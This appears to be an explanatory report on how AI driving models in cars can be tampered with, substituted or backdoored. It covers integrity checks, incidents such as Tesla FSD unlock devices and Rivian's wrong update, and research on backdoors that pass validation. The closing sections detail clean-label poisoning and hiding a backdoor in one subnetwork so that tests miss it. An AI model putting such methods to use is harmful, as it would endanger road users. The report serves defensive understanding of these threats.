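# Tampering with and substituting the AI models in road vehicles

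## What is a vehicle's AI model, and what counts as tampering or substitution?

An AI model in a road vehicle is a trained neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that turns sensor readings into outputs the car can act on, such as the positions of nearby pedestrians or a steering command. It is stored in the car as a set of files, which can be changed. Tampering means changing part of a model so that it is no longer the one the manufacturer validated, or tested and accepted for that vehicle. Substitution means replacing the model with a different one, including an old version or one meant for another car. An outside attacker, an employee, a supplier or the car's owner might do either. A process defect, meaning an error in building, labelling, releasing or installing software, can also leave a car with the wrong model without an attack.

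### What the models do in current cars

Engineers have traditionally split driving into modules. Perception finds the lanes, signs, vehicles and people around the car. Planning chooses a route and a path through these surroundings, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, which Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote for two European Union bodies in 2021, describes this division. At the time, neural networks were used mainly for perception, and learned planning was "still in its infancy".

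That judgement is now dated. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a move to end-to-end driving, in which one network takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with such a network. Rivian has announced a similar system that the driver must supervise, as have Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker NVIDIA, working together. In a modular car, a corrupted perception model still feeds planning software, and if that software is written as explicit rules, people can read it and build limits into it. An end-to-end car may have no such software between the altered numbers and the steering, although a manufacturer can add independent checks.

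Other models work on images of the driver. Since 7 July 2026, the EU has required every new car and van to have a distraction warning and emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The French government's information site, Service-Public, describes the distraction warning as a camera behind the steering wheel that monitors the driver's attention. Neither page mentions neural networks, but Dede and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of computer-vision methods relied on them by 2021. Even a basic new car therefore probably carries more than one model.

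It is harder to say exactly how those models are structured. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from August 2026, cautions that companies running driverless cars may use learned planning without publishing the design. The most detailed public descriptions are of research models.

### What a deployed model consists of

One such model is *METEOR for Autoware*, from the Autoware Foundation, whose open-source project develops self-driving software. The model's deployable version dates from September 2026. It takes images from eight cameras and performs twelve tasks at once, including detecting vehicles, reading traffic lights and proposing a path for the next three seconds. Its publishers say it must not control a vehicle on public roads, but it has the parts that a production model would need.

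The largest part is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model outputs. METEOR has 54 million of them. A person can't interpret a weight on its own, because no single number stands for a concept such as "pedestrian". The weights need a network structure that specifies which numbers multiply which inputs and in what order. In METEOR, both are in ONNX, an exchange format that many tools can read. A separate settings file records the order of the cameras, the image size and the meaning of each output. The package also includes a list of checksums, one for every file.

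The settings deserve as much protection as the weights. In a sister project, the Autoware Foundation's *VAD for Autoware*, six camera images must arrive in the same order as in training, starting with front and then back. Swapping those two would leave the weights unchanged but put the rear view where the model was trained to receive the front view. Automotive engineers call such a setting an "application parameter", which VDA Quality Management Center's *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026), a draft of the German car industry's scheme for assessing development work, defines as a software variable whose data can change and which influences how the system behaves.

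Some settings are specific to one car. Calibration data record where each camera sits and how its lens projects the scene, and METEOR uses them as input along with the images. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*, an open-source driver-assistance system, the delay between a steering command and the car's response varies between car models and even between cars of the same model, and the driving model relies on an accurate figure for it. Because a manufacturer can't expect all the settings to be identical across a fleet, a wrong value is harder to recognise than a wrong weight.

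The METEOR package leaves out the compiled program, which a car also needs. A compiler translates the network into instructions for the particular graphics chip in the driving computer, the vehicle computer that runs driver-assistance or self-driving models. NVIDIA's compiler, TensorRT, produces a file containing the network structure, nearly all the weights, chip-level routines and links to any extra code the network uses. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* warns developers that loading such a file from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted code, because the format has no sandbox to confine what the code can do. An attacker who substitutes a model file could therefore run their own program on the driving computer, as well as cause the model to misread the road.

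A vehicle's AI model is the trained network it runs. It consists of the weights, the structure and the settings needed to run them, whether still in an exchange format or already compiled.

### From training data to the driving computer

Suppose a supplier develops a model for a carmaker's front cameras. The work begins with recordings from a fleet of cars driven by people. A data team selects the useful scenes, and human annotators or software label them. METEOR used no human labels; its software derived the right answers from laser-scanner and position data. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote that entire project, including the label generator and the training program, while people set goals and reviewed results. Those who handle a driving model may therefore now include AI models as well as people.

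Machine-learning engineers then train the network on data-centre computers. NVIDIA's *In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes separate systems for training, for simulation and validation, and for driving in the car, so the model has to move between machines at least twice. Engineers may start from a network that another company has trained, which Dede and colleagues count as part of the supply chain. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training for end-to-end systems. The network first learns to copy competent human drivers. Engineers then reward it for safe outcomes in situations that recordings of ordinary driving seldom contain. Many of these situations are simulated.

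The trained network is usually too large or too slow for a car, so engineers compress it. They can train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation), remove weights that contribute little (pruning), or store each weight with fewer digits (quantization). METEOR's developers used pruning to set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero in most of the network, and on NVIDIA's in-car chip the network calculates with 8-bit whole numbers. Because compression deliberately changes the weights, tampering has to be defined as a change to the model that was compressed, compiled and then passed its tests, rather than as any difference from the originally trained model.

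Deployment engineers compile the network, which makes it run much faster. In an older article on NVIDIA's developer site, engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox reported that compiled networks ran 2 to 6 times faster than the originals at 32-bit precision and 9 to 19 times faster with 8-bit numbers. But the compiled file differs from its source in ways nobody chose individually. NVIDIA's guide for car computers (2026) explains that the compiler times several routines for each layer of the network and keeps the fastest. Timings fluctuate, so two builds from the same network can contain different routines and give slightly different outputs. A finished build gives the same output for the same input, apart from a few special operations. By default, NVIDIA guarantees a build only on the same operating system, processor type, graphics chip and compiler version that produced it.

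Zoox's engineers also found a compiler bug at this step, which had made one network slightly worse at labelling the regions of an image. They compared builds from two compiler versions layer by layer, measuring the median error at each layer, and traced the problem to the layers that enlarge the image data. NVIDIA fixed the bug in a later version. The network's design and training were not at fault, so testing only the uncompiled network would have missed the problem.

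Validation should catch such problems if the testers use the right file. The Automotive SPICE text in *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing*, from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, distinguishes a "trained" model from a "deployed" one. Developers test the trained model, derive the deployed model from it, and test again with data they never used for training. The deployed model then goes to the engineers who integrate it with the rest of the software, and the carmaker later tests the whole vehicle. Nebot and Berrio Perez add replay in shadow mode, in which the new model proposes paths for recorded drives without controlling anything, and developers score those paths for safety and comfort.

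The release follows the tests. VDA Quality Management Center uses "release" to mean a product delivered to a customer with a defined set of functions and properties. It assigns one process to the supplier that delivers the release and another to the customer that monitors the supplier. That customer is often another supplier. For example, Mobileye, whose driver-assistance chips brought in about 91% of its revenue in 2025, sells them to carmakers mainly through Tier 1 suppliers, the companies that deliver finished parts to the assembly plant. A model supplied with a chip sold this way passes through at least three companies before anyone drives the car.

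The last step is to deliver the model to the vehicle on the production line, in a workshop or through an over-the-air update, which is software sent by radio. The driving computer stores the model, and cars with secure boot check each piece of software at start-up before running it. The model file can still change form at this stage. For example, the VAD software compiles its network on the local machine at first launch and saves the result next to the original, so the program that runs did not exist when the developers released the model. This is acceptable for VAD because it works only in a simulator, but in a production car it would break the rule that developers test the deployed model first.

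### Where tampering and substitution begin and end

In a simple case of tampering, a technician edits a few weights in an installed pedestrian detector so that it reports fewer people. The file keeps its name, version number and nearly all its content. In a simple case of substitution, a workshop installs the model from a closely related car whose cameras sit higher. Nobody has altered that file, and it may work very well in the car it came from.

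Much of the public discussion of attacks on driving AI concerns adversarial inputs, which differ from tampering because the attacker changes the scene and not the model. Dede and colleagues showed an example in which a sticker-like pattern on a "keep right" sign led a sign-recognition model to classify it as "priority road". The model's weights did not change, so protecting the model file would not have prevented the error. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, slides for the testing company DEKRA, Wallace Ruiz lists the two threats separately. He recommends more robust training and checks on inputs and outputs against altered signs, and supplier verification and traceability against manipulated models.

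Unlocking a disabled feature changes a permission and leaves the model as it was. Some cars carry driver-assistance software that the owner may use only after paying, or only in certain countries. If an owner gets round the restriction, the model gives the same outputs as before, but the car may now act on them. The two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart, because a permission and a model setting can both be entries in a configuration file. One test is to run the same recorded images, with the same calibration, through the model before and after the change. Someone has changed the model if the outputs differ, and a permission if the outputs match and the car can only do more with them. The unlocked feature may still be unsafe, since the manufacturer may never have tested it for the roads in the owner's country.

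### Hashes and digital signatures

Replaying images is slow and can never cover every scene, so engineers usually compare files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A toy version shows the idea. Take a "model" with four weights, 12, 7, 30 and 5. Multiply the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97:

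12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136, remainder 39.

The developer notes down 39. If someone later changes the third weight from 30 to 31, the sum becomes 139 and the remainder 42, and the mismatch shows the change without anyone comparing the weights one by one. This toy version is easy to cheat, because weights of 14, 6, 30 and 5 also give a sum of 136 and a remainder of 39. SHA-256, the real hash function that METEOR's checksum list uses, produces a 256-bit fingerprint and is designed to make it impractical to find a second file with the same one.

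Comparing a file's hash with a reference copy reveals tampering only if the attacker cannot change the reference copy too. METEOR's checksum list can catch a damaged download, but it is in the same online folder as the model, so someone able to replace the model there could also replace the list. A digital signature solves this problem by showing that the holder of a given key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The manufacturer computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. The car checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to make signatures. An attacker who alters the file can easily compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the secret key.

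### Four properties of a sound model

A deployed model should be unchanged, from the right source, current, and validated for the vehicle it runs in. It can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other three.

Suppose a storage cell in the driving computer wears out and a single 0 in the stored model becomes a 1. The manufacturer signed this release, and it is the latest version and right for the car, but this copy has changed. Comparing its hash with that of the original release will reveal the change.

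A model can come from the wrong source even when every bit of it is correct. Suppose a supplier's engineer loads the current release into a customer's car, but the file is signed with a development key instead of the manufacturer's own. The car drives as it should, but if it accepts this file, it will accept any other file signed with the development key, including models the manufacturer has never examined.

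An outdated model is harder to catch because it passes the usual checks. Suppose the manufacturer released a model last year, found that it overlooked cyclists at dusk, and replaced it. The old file still has its genuine signature, and its hash still matches the old record. An attacker with a copy of that file can restore the weakness without a signing key or machine learning skills, provided the car accepts the old version.

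The fourth failure is installing a current, genuine, unaltered model in the wrong car. METEOR's publishers say the network still runs with a different camera arrangement, but they do not guarantee its accuracy. The car may show no error message. Hashes and signatures alone can't detect this failure or the previous one, because the file doesn't establish which release is the latest or which car it is in. The manufacturer can include a version number and vehicle type in the signed data, but the car must then compare them with values it can trust.

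A model can also meet all four demands and still be dangerous. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a detector might find pedestrians reliably except when a particular pattern is in view. The effect looks much like that of the sticker on the sign, but here somebody planted the weakness in the weights. If they did so after validation, it is tampering, and comparing the file's hash with that of the validated file will reveal it. If they did so earlier, by adding doctored examples to the training data, the manufacturer tested, approved and signed the backdoored model, and every later check will confirm that the car is running the approved file.

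## Who could change the model, and what has already happened?

To change a vehicle's model, a person has to reach it at some stage between the training data and the driving computer, and that stage largely determines how many cars are affected. Editing the stored file in a parked car changes only that car, but making the same edit just before the manufacturer signs the file changes every car that installs the release, and they will all accept it because the signature is genuine.

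A wrong model can come from a remote attacker, an owner, an insider, a supplier or a process defect. Plenty of public evidence covers weaknesses in connected services and what owners do to their own cars, but there is very little about insiders.

### Remote attackers

A remote attacker starts from a connection that the car or its manufacturer keeps open, such as a phone app, an owner's web account or the car's radio link. To change the driving model, the attacker then has to get into a computer in the car, cross the internal network to the driving computer, write to its storage and defeat any check on the stored files. Alternatively, the attacker could break into the manufacturer's systems and put an altered model into an update. That is probably harder, but every car that installed the update would get the altered model.

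In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely entered a Jeep Cherokee through its Uconnect multimedia system and took over the steering and brakes, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*, a Czech news report. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a fix, according to *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Miller and Valasek did not alter a trained model, but an attacker who wanted to replace one remotely would have to get from the entertainment system to the car's controls in much the same way.

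Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have since examined 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software, from reports dated January 2022 to September 2024, to see where attackers could get in. They sorted the flaws by the software affected, by severity and by the stage of development at which each arose, and compared the results with research covering 2010 to 2019. External applications, which include phone apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for the largest share, at 36.2%, followed by software built into the vehicle, such as navigation and keyless entry, at 23.5%.

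The external share has nearly tripled since the earlier research, according to New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*. Almost 45% of the flaws were rated high severity and another 16% critical, compared with only 5% critical in an earlier study. The number of ordinary web weaknesses surprised the Swedish team, Centrum.cz reports. One was SQL injection, in which an attacker manipulates the link between an application and its database to reach restricted data. Web security specialists have known about this for decades, so an intruder can begin with little knowledge of cars.

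None of this measures how many cars attackers have entered. Public reports depend on what researchers and companies discover and disclose, so part of the shift could reflect where people have been looking (Market Business News, *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*). According to Sözcü, only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Basu also stressed that not every flaw can be attacked remotely or gives access to the driving controls. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) analysed 1,663 vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024 and found a similar shift from embedded software to external applications. But the two studies share authors and cover overlapping years, so neither independently confirms the other.

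Researchers who have broken into vehicles' connected services have mostly obtained data. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) describes how, in 2022, security researchers got into internal systems of several manufacturers through poorly secured APIs, the interfaces that let one program request data from another. They retrieved location histories and personal data from thousands of vehicles. Such access would matter most for a fleet's models if the same weak interfaces led to the update servers, but nothing in the case shows that they did.

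Researchers at Fortify Labs broke into the systems of the BYD Shark 6, obtained location data and information about phone calls made in the vehicle, and showed that they could operate its headlights and wipers, according to the Focus.ua report *Программное обеспечение автомобилей имеет сотни уязвимостей*. Operating the wipers means sending commands that the vehicle carries out, which is more than reading a customer database but much less than writing to the driving computer's storage.

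Security competitions give a better idea of what skilled people can do. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) collects 649 exploitable vulnerabilities, 592 of them from competitions covering 48 vehicles, or about twelve per vehicle. Some of the flaws require physical access, so the total overstates what a remote attacker could do. The results still suggest that a determined team would usually find a way into a modern car, and that the model needs protection that holds even after someone has got in.

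### Owners and others with physical access

An owner can reach the car's connectors without breaking in and has no time limit. A workshop technician or a thief has the same access for a shorter period. All three would be changing the model after it has been released and delivered to the car, so each change affects one vehicle. But owners can share a method, and a seller can turn it into a product.

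In 2026, some Tesla owners used plug-in devices costing about €500 to switch on Full Self-Driving (FSD) in countries where regulators had not approved it, according to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The devices connect to the CAN bus, the internal network that carries messages between a car's control units. They work because Tesla builds the same computer into every car and relies on a regional software lock to keep FSD off, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving*.

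These owners changed a permission and left the weights as Tesla had released them. In Turkey, the device sends signals that mimic confirmation that the car has FSD, and it works only if the owner has already bought the package or has an active subscription, according to the technology site DonanımHaber's *Tesla, Türkiye’de yasa dışı FSD kullanan araçlara gizlice müdahale etti*. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) reports that some distributors claim unplugging the device restores the stock settings. Both details suggest that the device unlocks a function already in the car rather than installing a new network. This conclusion rests on reports of how the devices work, though, not on a comparison of model files.

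In April 2026, Tesla began remotely disabling FSD on cars with these devices. According to Electrek, the company monitored vehicle logs for abnormal behaviour, woke the affected cars over their data connection, and returned them to Autopilot, its more basic driver assistance. Owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported this. In China, Tesla permanently banned some owners from FSD, including people who had paid for it. Tesla also warned owners by email that they were "100% liable for any accident that occurs" with an unauthorised device, and that it might refuse warranty repairs.

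The reports differ on whether Tesla notified owners. According to DonanımHaber, Tesla removed FSD from Turkish cars without any message. Teslarati quotes a notice from Tesla telling owners that the car had detected a third-party device, that some assistance functions were off, and that a coming update might restore some of them. Tesla may since have restored FSD for some banned owners. *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026), a blog post by the accessory seller Basenor, cites users on X who reported this on 28 August 2026. The post is the only account, and Tesla hasn't confirmed it.

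Tesla's ability to wake a car, examine its software configuration and change what it does, all without the owner's knowledge, can help protect models. It let Tesla find an unauthorised device from its effects and act on the car within weeks of the devices spreading. But the same ability would be just as useful to an attacker who gained control of it.

The legal consequences have gone furthest in South Korea. The Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency booked 80 people as suspects and seized 21 devices, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode*. Some had bought devices from Europe or China. One, who works in the IT industry, reportedly built a device using information from the code-sharing site GitHub. The suspects also exchanged advice on how to stop the car from recording the activation, which would weaken the kind of log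 monitoring that Tesla relied on.

The charges fall under the Motor Vehicle Management Act, which bans people from arbitrarily changing, installing, adding or deleting software that may affect a vehicle's safe operation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $15,000. The wording seems broad enough to cover an owner who replaced the driving model itself, although the police do not allege that. A police official said the investigation had confirmed safety risks, including that FSD might misjudge driving conditions or act against the driver's intentions. The newspaper does not report a crash.

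Owners could unlawfully unlock FSD on an estimated 180,000 Teslas in South Korea. The country allows FSD only on Teslas built in the United States, which a trade agreement exempts from Korean safety certification. The Model 3 and Model Y sold in South Korea come from Shanghai and have not passed that certification. The market research firm Carisyou Data Lab counted 229,311 Teslas on Korean roads in August, of which 47,458 could legally use FSD. Government data from May put the total at 180,684 and the number that could legally use FSD at 4,292, according to UA.News' *Seoul police investigate 80 Tesla drivers over illegal FSD unlocking*.

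The two counts differ elevenfold on the number of cars allowed to use FSD, but nearly agree on the number not allowed to use it, at about 182,000 and 176,000. These figures are upper limits on how many cars could use the device, because it reportedly works only if the owner has already paid for FSD. Teslarati says over 100,000 owners in China have installed such modifications, but it gives no source, so the figure deserves little weight.

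Owners also openly change the model itself. sunnypilot is free driver-assistance software derived from openpilot, and it runs on a separate device that the owner connects to the car. According to the project's website, it supports more than 340 cars and has thousands of users. In December 2023 its developers added a menu for choosing among driving models, according to the release notes of sunnypilot (2024). The user picks a model by name, and the device downloads it and uses it in place of the previous one to propose how to drive.

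The notes name at least fourteen models dated between October 2023 and July 2024, with names such as Night Strike, Duck Amigo and Notre Dame. The models are not interchangeable because their inputs, outputs and supported functions differ. A model from February 2024 directly outputs the curvature the car should follow, and its successor from June also takes past curvature as an input. Some functions, including one that lets the user move the car's position in the lane, work only with the older models. The surrounding software therefore has to check which model is loaded. Otherwise, a setting that was harmless with one model could do nothing, or something unexpected, with the next.

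The choice is now also available from a remote dashboard. Anyone who got into a user's account there might be able to change which model drives the car, although there is no report of this happening. People have ordinary reasons to use the menu. One user on the project's site complains of being frightened by each Tesla update and likes being able to adjust the driving style. This counts as substitution because the carmaker validated none of these networks, but it is neither hostile nor secret. It shows that changing a driving model can be as easy as choosing from a menu when the designers allow it, and that the locks around the model are what make it difficult in production cars.

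### Insiders

An insider already has the access that an outsider would have to steal. An annotator can mislabel scenes, a machine-learning engineer can change the training program, and a release engineer can choose the file that is sent for signing. The altered model then goes to every car that installs the release. The United Nations' official list of vehicle threats includes abuse of privileges by staff.

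The best-known case of sabotaged training happened outside the car industry. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial products were not affected, and denied reports that the interference had disrupted thousands of graphics processors and cost more than $10 million. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

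No vehicle ran the affected models, but the case is still relevant because a junior member of staff was able to interfere with training at a company with large engineering resources. It is weaker evidence that someone could get a flawed model onto the road. Colleagues can see when a training run has been spoiled, so a saboteur with that aim would need training to look successful and validation scores to stay high. That takes more skill and probably knowledge of which scenes the testers use, which an insider is most likely to have.

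### Suppliers

Carmakers let suppliers provide parts of the model or things it depends on, such as labelled data, a pretrained network, a compiler, or a camera with its own software. An error or an intruder at a supplier can therefore affect the model before the carmaker begins its own tests, and can also affect every other customer that uses the part.

*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) identifies risks in third-party code libraries, the servers that build software, over-the-air channels and middleware, which carries messages between programs. In ROS 2, an open-source framework common in robotics, isolation flaws could let someone tamper with those messages or put them out of step, so that perception and control no longer refer to the same moment. The car could then steer according to a scene that had already changed, even though the model's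 weights were intact and a hash of its file still matched.

Basu, Staron and their colleagues ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development, and found 827 vulnerable libraries. Some of these libraries appeared in more than one project, so a single weak component could affect several systems. Market Business News cautions that finding a vulnerable library in a project does not prove that every vehicle with related software contains an exploitable version.

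In December 2024, researchers revealed that location data for about 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles had been accessible online through unsecured cloud credentials that an outside vendor used, New Atlas reports. The lapse compromised privacy and did not involve a driving model. But a supplier that trains or stores models also needs credentials for the computers that hold them, and a similar lapse there could let an intruder alter a model file. A separate question is whether a supplier could deliver a backdoored model that passes the carmaker's tests, and the evidence on that comes from experiments.

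### Process defects

A process defect can arise at any stage and requires no special access, since the people who cause it are doing their normal jobs. The clearest documented example is from the release stage at Rivian, an American electric-vehicle maker.

On 13 November 2023 Rivian sent owners of its pickups and SUVs the wrong build as software update 2023.42. The update hung before finishing, and most infotainment functions stopped working. Rivian's software head, Wassym Bensaid, told Electrek that in the final step somebody had selected the wrong link, which came with the wrong security certificate. A certificate ties a signing key to its holder, so a car can tell whose software it is receiving. Electrek attributed the mistake to a copy-and-paste error.

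The right build had been running for over a month on at least 1,000 test vehicles, but that testing offered no protection once a different file was sent out. The wrong build had been on at least two developers' cars, which the bad certificate did not affect. The same problem can arise when testing a model update. If a test car trusts a certificate that customers' cars don't, a successful test on it can't show that the update will install properly for customers.

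According to Rivian's filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783*, 2024), the company recognised the problem within two hours and cancelled the update, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it. Rivian issued a corrected version on 15 November, and all of those vehicles had it by 19 November. Bensaid estimated that the error affected about 3% of the company's consumer vehicles, which would imply a fleet of roughly 49,000. Cancelling the update early probably prevented most of them from installing it.

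The failure affected only infotainment, and Bensaid said the critical systems continued to operate. Rivian still declared a safety defect because drivers might have been unable to use the defroster controls and could have lost visibility through the windscreen. It knew of no crashes or injuries. It said it would check builds several times before release and try updates on ordinary customers' cars before sending them more widely.

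Rivian found out quickly because owners reported dead screens. Owners would have much less to report if a car had the wrong pedestrian detector, since it would start, drive and brake normally until it failed to detect someone. The incident also points to an insider risk, because anyone who can send the wrong build by accident might be able to do so on purpose, unless a second person has to approve it.

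The wrong software can also get into a car through spare parts. In December 2024 Chrysler recalled 295 rear-view camera modules sold under Mopar, its parts brand, because they contained incorrect software and might not show an image. According to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Campaign 24E109000*, a copy of the regulator's entry, dealers update modules already in cars and the company buys back any uninstalled ones. The entry labels the total as vehicles, but the recall covers parts, so fewer than 295 cars may have had one installed.

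It is unclear from the entry how the incorrect software got into the modules, and there is no sign that the modules ran a neural network. The case is relevant because a genuine spare part can bring the wrong software into a car that left the factory with the right software. A check at the end of the production line would not detect this. The repair is also slower than Rivian's because a dealer has to handle each module, which affects the cost of a recall.

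### Hostile replacement in customers' cars

None of these cases involved an attacker who replaced the driving model in a customer's car. The people who changed the model, such as sunnypilot's users, chose to do so in their own cars, and the malicious cases, such as the one at ByteDance, didn't involve cars. The vulnerability studies count weaknesses rather than what attackers did with them, so they don't show whether such an attack has happened elsewhere.

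There are two reasons to expect model replacement to be rare. Personal data are easier to reach than a driving computer, and New Atlas describes them as a far more common target than steering or brakes. Someone who wants FSD where it is not approved can buy a €500 device instead of training a network. But a replaced model could go unnoticed. If it drove normally nearly all the time, an investigator looking into a missed pedestrian might take it for an ordinary error of the genuine model, and would discover the replacement only by comparing the installed file with the released one. The lack of a case here is therefore weak evidence that nobody has replaced a model.

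The table shows how each route relates to the stages of a model's life cycle. "Indirectly" means that a person must first either take over someone else's access or work through an earlier stage.

| Route | Data and training | Build and release | Delivery | Installed car | Closest documented case | Vehicles exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | Jeep Cherokee, 2015: steering and brakes, no trained model | About 1.4 million recalled |
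| Owner or other person with physical access | No | No | No | Yes | FSD devices, 2026: permission changed, weights did not | 80 suspects and 21 devices in Seoul; at most about 180,000 ineligible Teslas in South Korea |
| Insider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | ByteDance, 2024: training of research models, not automotive | None |
| Supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes, in finished parts | Indirectly | Volkswagen Group, 2024: location data, no driving model | About 800,000 |
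| Process defect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through repairs | Rivian, 2023: wrong build, infotainment only; Mopar, 2024: camera modules with incorrect software | 1,463 vehicles; 295 modules |

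## Can a model be made to pass its tests and fail on the road?

Researchers have built backdoored models that do well on ordinary tests but fail when a chosen trigger appears. These models read traffic signs, detect people by laser or choose how to drive. The experiments used public datasets, simulators and small robots, not production cars. The results still matter for production cars because manufacturers use the same kinds of test to decide whether a model is safe to release.

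### How a backdoor gets in

A network learns a backdoor the same way it learns everything else. Suppose thousands of training images teach it that a red octagon means "stop". If some other images contain a small coloured square and are labelled "speed limit 80", it will also learn that the square means "speed limit 80". The training program cannot distinguish the association the developers wanted from the one they did not.

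*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes three realistic ways to plant a backdoor in a model. A supplier or public website can provide a ready-made network that already contains one. An insider or malware on the training servers can add doctored examples during training, and the malware can also alter the training program. After release, an attacker can create a backdoor by flipping bits in the memory of the computer that runs the model.

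Doctored examples with false labels are fairly easy to spot, because a reviewer can compare each label with its picture. A clean-label attack evades this check by leaving every label correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to objects that belong to one class, such as cars, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. On the road, the network can then misclassify a cyclist bearing the trigger as a car.

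### What an accuracy score misses

Take a model that correctly classifies 98,000 of 100,000 test images, a score of 98%. Now suppose that one of those images contains the trigger, and that a backdoor makes the model get it wrong. The score becomes

97,999 / 100,000 = 97.999%.

Chance alone moves the score much more than this. If the testers drew a different random set of 100,000 images, the score would typically shift by about

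√(0.98 × 0.02 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00044,

or 0.044 percentage points, which is 44 images. The backdoor works every time its trigger appears, yet its effect on the score is 44 times smaller than the ordinary variation between test sets. The testers could inspect the errors one by one, but they would have 2,001 to look at.

This example favors the testers because it assumes that the test set contains the trigger. If the trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 road images, a random test set of 100,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none. An attacker would probably choose a rarer trigger, and then the test score would not change.

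### A backdoor in one configuration out of many

Oygenblik and colleagues made testing harder by hiding a backdoor in a SuperNet, a large network that can contain as many as 10<sup>19</sup> smaller ones. These subnetworks share weights but differ in the number and width of their layers. A computer can switch between them while running, without loading another file, to trade accuracy for speed. In the team's example, a self-driving car slows down in a storm and uses a large, accurate subnetwork to read signs. In sunshine the car drives faster and needs a smaller, faster subnetwork.

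A SuperNet's subnetworks share weights, so a backdoor in one tends to spread to the others. Researchers trained a SuperNet to recognise German traffic signs with about 96% accuracy, then continued the training with a black square added to 10% of the images. Nearly every subnetwork they sampled misread signs with the square, so a tester could have found the backdoor in almost any of them. Restricting the extra training to one subnetwork did little to contain the backdoor, and many others still misread signs with the square more than half the time.

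VillainNet confines the backdoor to one chosen subnetwork by training for two goals. The chosen subnetwork must give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, while the others must still give the right answer to the same images. The further a subnetwork is from the chosen one, the more the second goal counts. This distance can be based on the amount of computation, the arrangement of layers or the number of shared weights.

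How an attacker measures the distance between subnetworks determines which ones get the backdoor. In one SuperNet, a deep, narrow subnetwork and a shallow, wide one both need about 182 million calculations per image, but their structures differ by 40% of the largest possible difference. Measuring distance by structure would separate the two, while an attacker who measured it by computation would tend to affect both, and could thereby tie the backdoor to a driving condition such as a storm.

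The team attacked two SuperNets, targeting six subnetworks in each, using two public datasets. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs. They report a success rate of about 99%, but results for individual targets ranged from 75% to 99.9%. The lowest rates came from one of the SuperNets trained on signs, where the attack worked on 75% of triggered images in the smallest subnetwork and 81% in the largest. Accuracy on clean sign images stayed between about 94% and 96%.

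The backdoor sometimes affected subnetworks the attackers had not targeted. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the largest subnetwork was not the target but still gave the attacker's answer for 72% of triggered images.

To estimate how much testing it would take to detect the backdoor, the team made twelve poisoned versions of one SuperNet trained on signs and sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each. The backdoor stood out in between 4 and 67 of the 1,000, depending on the version. A tester would therefore have to sample 15 to 250 subnetworks, and 66 on average, before expecting to find one that revealed it. A few difficult versions raise the average, and in half the versions the figure was below 28.

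If 4 subnetworks in 1,000 reveal the backdoor, a tester who picks 250 at random has only a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and needs to pick about 750 for a 95% chance. The researchers also knew the trigger when they counted. A real tester would have to find it, so the factor of 66 multiplies the work of a search that may fail.

A carmaker knows which subnetworks its software can select, which this calculation leaves out. If the car uses only twenty, the carmaker can test those twenty and ignore the rest, because a backdoor in a subnetwork that never runs does no harm.

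Georgia Tech's publicity went well beyond these results. The experiments consisted of classifying small still images, with no vehicle or driving simulator. Yet *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* describes attackers who take control of a self-driving taxi, hold its passengers hostage and threaten to crash it, and says the flaw can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI. A misread sign could make a car do something dangerous, but it would not let an attacker steer the car.

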